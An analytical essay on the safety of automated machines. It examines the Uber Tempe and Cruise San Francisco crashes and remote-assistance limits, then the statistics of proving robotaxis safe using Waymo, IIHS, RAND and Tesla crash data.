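Boeing relied on pilots to respond almost ideally, and Waymo relied on its cars' requests for help arriving a few at a time. In both cases, the event that created the need for help also made the help less effective. The false sensor reading that activated MCAS also set off alerts that distracted the pilots. The power cut made Waymo's cars uncertain at many junctions at once and filled the streets with traffic.

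The chance that a machine gets into trouble and nobody rescues it is

$$P(\text{no rescue}) = P(\text{needs help}) \times P(\text{help fails} \mid \text{needs help}).$$

The last term is the chance that help fails *in the situations where the machine needs it*. Designers can badly underestimate this chance if they measure how people respond in a quiet simulator or on an ordinary day. Suppose a machine needs help once in 10,000 hours. If people fail to help in 1% of tests, engineers might expect one failure without rescue per million hours. But if people fail half the time in the conditions that cause the machine to need help, there will be one per 20,000 hours.

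A better test would therefore reproduce the cause of the problem along with its effect on the machine. Boeing could have fed the false reading into the simulator and let all the resulting alerts appear. Waymo could have simulated requests from the whole fleet at once. Engineers still have to think of the cause first, but these causes were fairly easy to imagine. An engineer authorised to check Boeing's work had asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor, and power cuts are common.

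### Why knowledge about people may not reach the engineers

Human-factors specialists study how people's abilities and limits affect their use of technology. For *Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development* (2023), Pir Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten professionals from Swedish car-industry companies about how this knowledge gets into automated vehicles. Five were human-factors experts, four were vehicle engineers, and one was both.

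Most of the experts said that companies used human-factors expertise mainly for the interface, such as the displays and controls. But the way a car drives also affects people such as pedestrians, who can't see the dashboard and have to judge from the car's movement whether it will stop. One expert cited a requirement that the vehicle never surprise other road users, and admitted that "we are not yet very good at managing such requirements." This requirement is hard to test because what surprises people depends on what they are used to.

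Most interviewees also reported little or no direct contact between human-factors experts and the developers of automated vehicles. One company tried to put an interface expert on every team but didn't have enough of them. Short development cycles left little time for studies with real users, and only a few interviewees mentioned doing any, usually for new functions. Human-factors experts have an interest in saying that companies need more of them, and ten people are too few to represent the industry. Still, the problems they describe would explain how an engineer could assume that drivers will stay attentive without hearing from anyone who knows how long attention lasts.

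### Does removing the supervisor remove the problem?

Developers of driverless cars reasonably answer much of this criticism by saying that if people are bad at supervising an automatic system, the car should drive without a supervisor. A robotaxi then doesn't rely on a distracted person to take the wheel, as Uber's test car did when it killed a pedestrian in 2018.

Remote assistance also avoids some of the difficulties Bainbridge described. In the earlier example, a car needs help once every 1,000 hours, so a driver gets practice about once every three years. A remote team looking after 1,000 such cars gets a request about once an hour when all the cars are driving. Its members can stay in practice and don't have to watch a quiet road for hours. The car can often wait for their advice at low speed or at a standstill, so a slow answer is more likely to cause a traffic jam than a crash. A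 jam can still be dangerous, for example if it holds up an ambulance.

But the San Francisco power cut shows that some of the problem remains. People still have to make the decisions that the car's designers couldn't fully automate, and a remote assistant has to understand each scene without having watched it develop. Many cars also share one team of assistants, so 1,000 robotaxis that come to dark traffic lights may have to wait for the same few people, while 1,000 human drivers could all decide what to do at the same time.

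A car without a supervisor still has to deal with other people on the street. During the power cut, police directed traffic at some junctions, and a driverless car has to understand their gestures. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to interact with its cars, so its system relies on people outside the company knowing what to do.

Bainbridge suggested deciding whether to rely on a person by how quickly a failure develops. If it develops within seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. If the process can safely wait for several minutes, a person may have time to work out what is happening. A robotaxi can therefore reasonably fall back on remote advice only where it can wait safely, and a place where one car can wait safely may not have room for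 fifty.

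## How do known weaknesses reach roads and workplaces?

Engineers who know that a machine has a weakness often rely on a backup, such as a watchful driver or a second braking system. People at the company can then put the machine on the road without feeling reckless. This is dangerous if the backup is also weak, or if someone later removes it for an unrelated reason.

Investigators have documented two accidents well enough to show in detail how known weaknesses reach the road. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary, hit a woman whom another car had just struck, then dragged her along the street.

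### Six seconds in Tempe

The test car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. the car was doing about 44 mph on one of Uber's regular test routes when the woman began to cross where there was no crosswalk.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The table uses the report's timings, but the labels in the last column are not the NTSB's.

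| Seconds before impact | What happened | Kind of weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Months earlier | Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, removed the second operator and rarely checked on the remaining one | Organisational |
| 6 to 1 | The operator looked down, away from the road | Human |
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman but classified her as a vehicle | Performance |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The laser scanner's classification switched between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle | Performance |
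| 5.2 to 2.5 | With each switch, the system discarded its record of her earlier positions | Specification |
| Throughout | The system had no goal of crossing outside a crosswalk to assign to a pedestrian | Specification |
| 1.5 | The system classified her as an unknown, stationary object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her | Performance and specification |
| 1.2 | The system recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second | Specification |
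| 0.2 | The system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, because full braking could no longer prevent the crash | Specification |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer | Human |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. It had slowed a little, mainly because it was about to turn right.

The radar had detected her from about 350 feet away, and at that speed the car could stop in 2.1 seconds. The sensors had given enough warning, but the software predicted her path badly. It combined an object's past positions with a typical goal for its type. For example, it expected a vehicle in the left lane to continue along that lane. When the classification changed, the software ignored the past positions and usually treated the object as stationary. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software kept reclassifying her and discarding her past positions. When a classification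 lasted for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, parallel to the car.

Changing labels are a performance insufficiency, while discarding her past positions is a specification insufficiency. The first weakness would have been much less dangerous without the second, because a system that kept the positions could have detected that something was moving steadily towards the car's lane, even if it couldn't identify the object.

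Uber knew that people crossed roads outside crosswalks. It used motorised dummies to train its operators to look out for them, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians during automated driving. But Uber's software did not properly account for them. It could in principle have predicted the crossing from the woman's movement alone, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, and it never once classified her as one.

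### How much the one-second delay mattered

Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid hard braking when its system detected dangers that weren't there. During that second, either the system was supposed to check the danger or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system didn't alert her when the delay began. Afterwards, it could brake hard only if this would prevent the crash entirely, not just to make it less severe. This behaviour was dangerous even though an engineer who had read the design could have predicted it.

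The delay is probably the best-known detail of the crash, but a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that removing it alone would have achieved little. The system also limited how abruptly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second. If braking had started at once, 1.2 seconds before impact, the speed lost by then would have been

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 \times 1.2^2 = 3.6 \text{ metres per second},$$

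or about 8 mph. The car was doing 43 mph at that moment, so it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20. With that setting, no delay and the system's maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared, the car would have slowed to roughly 27 mph by the moment of the actual impact, ignoring any lag in the brakes.

Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the death. In Volvo's simulations, it started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The car missed the woman in 17 of 20 simulated versions of her walk, because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the situation with a real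 car and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber had technical reasons for switching Volvo's system off. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one system's commands over the other's. Before the fatal crash, Uber relied on the operator instead of solving these problems. When it resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed the frequency of its radars and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority.

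### The operator as the last protection

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin responding, and it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash.

The NTSB also described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention in people who supervise a machine that rarely fails. This is one of Bainbridge's ironies of automation, and Uber could have expected it. In the ten months or so before the crash, the company had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. The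 NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat beside the operator in Uber's test cars and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified this task, assigned the task to the operator, and removed the second employee. The company told investigators that the change let it run more test cars. It also meant losing a second person who could watch the road and whose presence would have made it awkward for the operator to watch television.

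The software engineers relied on the operator when they delayed braking, and so did whoever decided to switch off Volvo's system. Managers then gave her an extra task and removed the person beside her. Each decision might have been tolerable on its own. Someone responsible for the safety of the whole operation could have noticed how much now depended on one person's attention, but the Uber division that tested the cars had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also its safety manager.

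The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. It uses this term for the shared values, attitudes and skills that determine how an organisation manages safety. In this case, the term covers checkable facts, such as who was responsible for assessing risks and how often anyone looked at the recordings.

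### A collision that Cruise's car misread

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators after the San Francisco crash, and the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their published reports into a single timeline, which the following account uses.

On October 2, 2023, a Cruise car with nobody on board set off from a traffic light beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds later.

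The Cruise car had already reduced its margin for error by accelerating from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was in its lane. It sped up because a learned component predicted, correctly, that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't account for that possibility. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she re-entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It sent the brake command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

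Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* says the technical report found that the car couldn't have predicted the accident. Koopman counters that the car had plenty of warning of a developing danger. These views are compatible. Nobody could have predicted exactly where the Nissan would throw the woman, but a driver doesn't need to know that to slow down near a pedestrian stranded in traffic.

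The car's front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again. Its software had misread the collision as a side impact, so it was pulling over. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a problem with the car's motion. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

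### Why pulling over increased the risk

The car was attempting a stable stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. Moving a car out of a traffic lane usually makes sense, but the plan assumes that nobody is trapped underneath.

A simple comparison shows how much depends on this assumption. Let $a$ be the expected harm that the car avoids by leaving the lane, $b$ the harm it does by moving if someone is trapped, and $q$ the probability that someone is. Moving reduces the expected harm only if

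$$q\,b < a.$$

Suppose that dragging a person is 1,000 times as harmful as waiting in the lane. The car should then move only if the probability that someone is trapped is below one in 1,000. The probability is almost certainly that low after an ordinary breakdown. Just after the car has hit something in front of it, the probability may be hundreds of times higher, enough that the car should wait.

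Shortly before the impact, the software was no longer tracking the woman as a pedestrian, but it still braked because the unidentified object ahead might be a person. That possibility evidently didn't stop it from pulling over two seconds later. Uber's software had similarly discarded information it had already gathered about the woman in Tempe.

The misreading was a performance insufficiency. The laser sensors detected objects poorly so close to the car, and although a side camera captured the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, the software failed to classify them. The car could also move off after a collision without confirmation from a person, which was closer to a specification insufficiency. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, but conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking.

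Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over, so they couldn't have stopped the manoeuvre from starting. One account in the Quinn Emanuel report describes seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing bumps, but according to Fortune (2024), investigators couldn't establish exactly what the remote team saw. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote advice after a collision, even if it blocks the road.

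Koopman suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis made Cruise's designers too eager to clear the lane. The reports don't confirm this, but Smart Cities Dive notes that people complained about stranded cars almost from the start of Cruise's San Francisco service in 2022, and that the cars were accused of getting in the way of emergency vehicles. If he is right, part of the pressure behind the design came from people who were worried about safety.

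### What Cruise did after the crash

Cruise's incident team first rated the crash as minor, then raised the rating about two hours later. At 3:45 a.m. someone stated clearly in the company's crisis channel that the car had moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 employees knew this by the time Cruise spoke to regulators and journalists that day.

Cruise played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging in its meetings with regulators. But the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that staff didn't mention the dragging, even though connection problems kept some officials from seeing it, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. The firm also said the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. City officials did see the full video and discussed the dragging. Journalists saw a version that ended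 at the moment of impact, and Cruise's first written report to NHTSA omitted the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise says the department acted partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at their first meeting. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff.

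The three weeks between the crash and the suspension may matter more for the safety of other machines. Cruise kept its cars on the road after the crash, and Vogt justified this by calling the event an "edge case" and "extremely rare". It probably was rare, but the company now knew that a car could drive off with someone underneath it, and it could have stopped its cars from moving after a collision until it had a better solution. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles only in November, after the suspension.

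The evidence on Cruise is less independent than the evidence on Uber. The NTSB is a public agency, whereas the law firm Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and GM. Bryant Walker Smith points out in a commentary for Stanford CIS that the firm's report omits GM's internal discussions. The lawyers didn't interview DMV staff, and the published version of Exponent's report has passages blacked out. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, so their admissions are more informative than their excuses.

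### An engineer who says he objected

The investigations in Tempe and San Francisco show more about what the companies did than about whether anyone inside them had objected. A lawsuit against Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, is about whether someone inside the company objected. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed it in a federal court in California on November 21, 2025.

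Gruendel alleges that he warned Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, and chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, that the company's robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also says that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door (Thubron, *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*). He says the company asked him to prepare a safety plan to show to two potential investors, then "gutted" it in the month the funding round closed. The round valued Figure at $39 billion, according to *Engineer says he was fired after warning* (Ngo, 2025). In his complaint, he says that Figure dismissed several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly, and that it fired him days after he raised concerns (*Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, Bloomberg Law, 2025).

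Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, that his allegations are false and that it will discredit them in court. No court had ruled when these reports appeared, and later news coverage appears to include no judgment or settlement. So far, the case shows only that a safety engineer has made these claims under his own name.

The robots' strength alone wouldn't settle whether they were unsafe, even if the court accepted the claim about it. Many industrial arms could fracture a skull too, which is why factories put them in cages. The risk also depends on how close people get and what stops the robot from hitting them. Gruendel's allegation about the safety plan therefore matters more than the one about skulls, because Figure would presumably have set out such precautions in the plan. The company expects to have more than 200,000 robots in factories and homes by 2029, and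 homes don't have cages to separate people from robots.

Other companies face similar accusations. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* describes a lawsuit in which a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI alleges that the company fired him for raising safety concerns about its chatbot.

### How far commercial pressure explains the failures

The evidence that people got hurt because companies rushed varies a good deal between the cases. In Tempe, Uber itself said that using one operator per car allowed it to test more cars, so it gained capacity by giving up a protection. But the NTSB blamed the company's safety culture and didn't find that a deadline had caused the crash. For Cruise, the claim that business interests led it to remove safety drivers too early is Koopman's inference. Any pressure from GM would have shown up mainly in the discussions that the Quinn Emanuel report leaves out. For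 Figure, commercial pressure is an allegation in a lawsuit.

Pressure can also weaken safety without anyone deciding to accept a danger. An extra operator costs money every day, and on most days she prevents nothing. A manager who removes her gets more test miles immediately, while any increase in risk may go unnoticed for months. Delaying the brakes to prevent false alarms is similar, because passengers and engineers notice every unnecessary stop but can't notice the braking that the delay would hold back in a future emergency. Companies can gradually remove protections this way while each step appears to be an improvement. This fits what happened at Uber, but showing how common it is would take evidence from many more companies.

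### Why investigated accidents are not a fair sample

Investigators choose these cases because something went badly wrong. They then search the company for weaknesses, and most organisations would have some to find.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 companies test automated cars, and 40 of them supervise their operators poorly. In a given year, 5% of those 40 have a serious crash, compared with 1% of the other 60. We would expect 2 crashes at the poorly supervised companies and 0.6 at the others. Investigators would then find poor supervision in about three-quarters of the crashes, although only 40% of companies have it. Nobody would investigate the 38 poorly supervised companies that had no crash. Someone who read only accident reports would therefore overestimate both how common poor supervision is and how often it leads to a serious crash.

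The Tempe case includes a real example of the same weakness causing no harm. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Nobody was crossing, so nothing happened, and without the later crash probably nobody would have known. Uber's cars had driven that test route about 50,000 times. Before the crash, the company had recorded 37 collisions and other incidents during automated driving. In 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car, and in none had the test car hit a pedestrian, so a manager looking at the list would have seen little reason to worry about jaywalkers.

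The bias can also make matters look better than they are. Near misses leave no wreckage, and companies have little reason to publish them. When the NTSB reported in 2019, 62 developers had permits to test automated cars in California, but only 16 nationwide had sent NHTSA a voluntary safety report. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the other companies had a safety manager or watched their camera recordings.

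Accident investigations can show how a machine's weaknesses combine with a company's decisions, and which protections other companies should check. Measuring how often this happens, or predicting how a fleet will perform on average, also requires counting the trips on which nothing went wrong.

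## Can tests and driving records prove a machine safe?

Engineers can count every trip, including the uneventful ones, to estimate how often a machine causes harm and learn whether it is predictable on average. But the worst harms are rare. American drivers cover roughly 90 million miles for every death, so an autonomous car can be far more dangerous than a human driver and still go a long time without killing anyone.

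### How many miles without a death

Let $p$ be the probability that a mile of driving leads to a death, and assume that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is then

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

To support a claim that a car's death rate is below $p$, its developers need a record that a car with rate $p$ would be unlikely to achieve. By convention, "unlikely" means a chance of at most 5%:

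$$e^{-pn} \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Statisticians call this 95% confidence, which means that a car exactly as dangerous as the limit would fail the test 95 times in 100. It doesn't mean that a car that passes is 95% likely to be safe.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock's report for the research organisation RAND, applied this to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. With $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$, a fleet has to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years.

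A single death makes the test much longer. The developers then need a record in which a car with rate $p$ would have only a 5% chance of causing *at most one* death:

$$e^{-pn}(1+pn) \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{4.74}{p}.$$

If one death occurs during the test, the car must drive about 435 million miles in total to pass, and a second death raises this to about 578 million. Developers should also fix the length of the test beforehand. A car exactly as dangerous as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing at 275 million miles with no deaths. If its developers may extend the test to 435 million miles after one death, its total chance of passing rises to nearly 8%.

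Passing would show only that the car is no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet whose true death rate was 20% lower than the human rate would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. The same hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish safety by test-driving before release.

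The human death rate also changes. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 for 2022. At that rate, 224 million miles would be enough, but only because human driving had become more deadly since 2013.

### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Peter Bishop, a reliability engineer, proposed a way round the problem soon after the RAND report appeared. In the mailing-list discussion *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (2016), he suggested counting crashes, because seat belts and airbags will still stop many crashes from becoming fatal when nobody is driving. He estimated that a million miles would be enough. Kalra and Paddock's own figures are 1.6 million miles without a reported crash and 3.9 million without a reported injury. Waymo used the same reasoning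 in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), where 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of minor collisions.

The proposal makes testing practical, but it measures only one of two factors:

$$\text{deaths per mile} = \text{crashes per mile} \times \text{deaths per crash}.$$

If a driverless car had half as many crashes as a human driver but each crash was three times as likely to kill, deaths would rise by 50%. Bishop's argument works if driverless cars' crashes are about as likely to kill as human drivers' crashes. They may not be, since driverless cars have a different mix of crashes.

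### Very high reliability and changing software

Two software-reliability researchers, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, had examined the limits of testing long before there were robotaxis. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), they asked what engineers may expect from a program that has never failed. Suppose the engineers start by treating every possible failure rate as equally plausible, and the program then runs for $t$ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another $s$ hours without failing is

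$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

After 1,000 faultless hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. A 99% chance would require 99,000 faultless hours first. By this calculation, testing cannot realistically show that a system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, because a billion hours is more than 100,000 years.

Engineers rarely start in complete ignorance, because they know how careful the design was and how similar programs have behaved. But Littlewood and Strigini argue that a feasible test can support such an extreme claim only if the engineers nearly believed it already. Most of the confidence then comes from that earlier belief, which somebody has to justify separately.

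These calculations also assume that the machine stays the same. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death and then receives an update with a defect that kills someone every 10 million miles on average. The fleet drove those 275 million miles with the old software, so they don't measure the risk of the new version. If an update changes only how the car parks, most of the evidence probably still applies. Engineers have to argue this from what they changed and how the parts of the program interact, because the old mileage can't show whether the update affected anything else.

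Waymo's published crash rates combine all its software versions. The company explains that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown, and that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. Both points are reasonable, but Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace one unchanged version would need well over a year to reach 275 million miles.

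### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas it analyses. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
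| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals here are rough calculations from crash counts, treating the human rate as exactly known. The first is the widest because it is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The reduction in these crashes has stayed similar as the fleet has grown, at 92% in Waymo's analysis of about 170 million miles and 94% at 220 million (Waymo, 2026).

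The newest peer-reviewed comparison on Waymo's list, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo's summary reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo calculates its later figures with the same methods but publishes them without a new peer review each time.

To make the comparison with human drivers fair, Waymo uses police-reported passenger-vehicle crashes from the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crowded streets have more crashes. It also raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers, on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries.

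### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), has not yet been peer-reviewed. The researchers started with the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA, many of which described trivial events, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. About 22% of the 736 crashes met that standard, including doubtful cases.

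Sixty-four of these crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often. They were rear-ended 40% less often, but the interval for that result includes no difference.

Judging crashes from short descriptions is subjective, though the researchers' ratings agreed with other information in the reports. The police were involved in 16% of the crashes the researchers rated as not worth reporting and in 68% of those rated as clearly reportable.

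Waymo and IIHS agree that the cars crash less, but their injury figures for individual cities differ a good deal.

| City | Human injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | The same, Teoh and colleagues | Reduction, Waymo | Reduction, Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 71% | 81% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 90% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 65% | 77% |

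Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate in San Francisco is more than five times as high as that of Teoh and colleagues. Unreported crashes explain only a small part of the gap, since adjusting for them in the same way would raise the lower estimate from 1.27 to about 1.9. Geography probably explains most of the rest. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, including quieter suburbs, whereas Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive. Waymo's choice seems fairer for judging its own cars, but the result depends heavily on which human drivers are used for comparison. The two estimates also cover different periods, and the independent figure for Los Angeles is based on only two Waymo crashes.

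Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than the human rate, but there was too little data for a reliable comparison. Collision Repair Mag notes that the researchers had only about 555,000 Waymo miles to examine, which means two crashes. Two crashes in that distance are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

### Can anyone compare deaths yet?

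Tests and driving records cannot prove a machine safe with any confidence. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

A comparison is more feasible with the larger total of 271.3 million miles, over which the same human rate would produce about six fatal crashes. A fleet with that rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so Waymo could claim a statistically clear improvement only if it had one or none. The company says it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths, and counts them together with serious injuries in the meantime. This is sensible, but a 95% reduction in the combined category doesn't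 establish the same reduction in deaths alone.

### Tesla and the missing miles

Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not how far their cars have driven. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that without mileage, outsiders can't know how often cars from companies other than Waymo crash. Tesla occasionally releases figures, and people have used them to reach opposite conclusions.

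*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports a claim by Tesla's head of AI in July 2026 that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents". Even a perfect record over that distance would prove little, because a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers in the cities IIHS studied would have about 1.5 police-reported crashes on average, and none about a fifth of the time. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), by a commentator critical of Tesla, counts three driverless crashes a month in the federal reports for May to July. If that count is right, Tesla's claim is true only if "notable" excludes those crashes.

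Motorhead counts 24 crashes of Tesla's driverless cars through September, in nearly 2 million miles. That is about 12 per million miles, three times the human rate of 4.06, but the federal reports include crashes that no ordinary driver would report to the police. If 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough to report, the share IIHS found for other companies' earlier crashes, its rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, below the human rate. NHTSA has since raised its reporting threshold, so Tesla's true share is probably higher than 22%. Someone would have to judge each of the 24 crashes from its description before claiming that Tesla's cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

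An earlier estimate has the further problem of comparing a rate of crashed vehicles with a rate of crashes. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, divides roughly 500,000 miles by nine crashes between July and November 2025, when the cars still carried safety monitors. Jacobs compares the resulting rate of one crash per 55,000 miles with one per 500,000 for human drivers. The human figure counts crashes, but a crash usually involves more than one vehicle. Waymo gives the national rates for 2022 as 1.9 crashes and 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles. A fleet's crash rate counts crashed vehicles, so the fairer comparison is one per 300,000 miles, which still makes Tesla look worse, but by less.

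Other reports give crash counts without the miles driven. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports 14 crashes in the service's first months, two of them with minor injuries. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, relays a count of eight crashes in the first two months of service for the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. Eight crashes could be a good or bad record, depending on whether the cars drove 10 million miles or 100,000.

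Some safety questions can be answered without mileage data. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the federal crash reports of every operator, then compared the mix of crash types with that of human drivers from 2021 to 2024. Crashes in which a car turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of the automated cars' crashes as of human drivers', and the share of single-vehicle crashes was at most little more than half as large. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the other vehicle only about 12% as often as it was hit.

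Jang's comparison shows how a company's cars tend to crash, but not how often. It also depends on how each company fills in the forms. For example, Waymo describes its driverless cars as having no operator, while Cruise listed a remote one, so a researcher who counted only cars listed as having no operator would study almost only Waymo's.

### Which roads, which drivers, which cars

Critics object that robotaxis drive in easier conditions than people do. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's data come entirely from urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand. Waymo replies that the human drivers in its comparison use streets in the same areas, and that neither group drives in much snow. This answers much of the objection about roads, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because it lacks hourly figures for human mileage. Waymo can also suspend its service in a flood,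 while the human benchmark still includes people who drive through it. Suspending service prevents crashes, but the resulting low crash rate is not evidence that the cars could drive safely in a flood.

The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars without modern safety features, so a careful passenger might want a stricter comparison. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than newer human-driven cars and 92% fewer than human-driven cars overall. The age of human-driven cars therefore explains very little of the difference. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers is harder because nobody records how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues consider the ordinary average a legitimate benchmark but warn that beating it doesn't make a fleet "safe".

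Professional drivers would be another natural comparison. Waymo says public data on them are too limited to cover a wide range of outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared the total crash rates of driverless cars with those of Uber drivers in San Francisco, but at that time Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles there.

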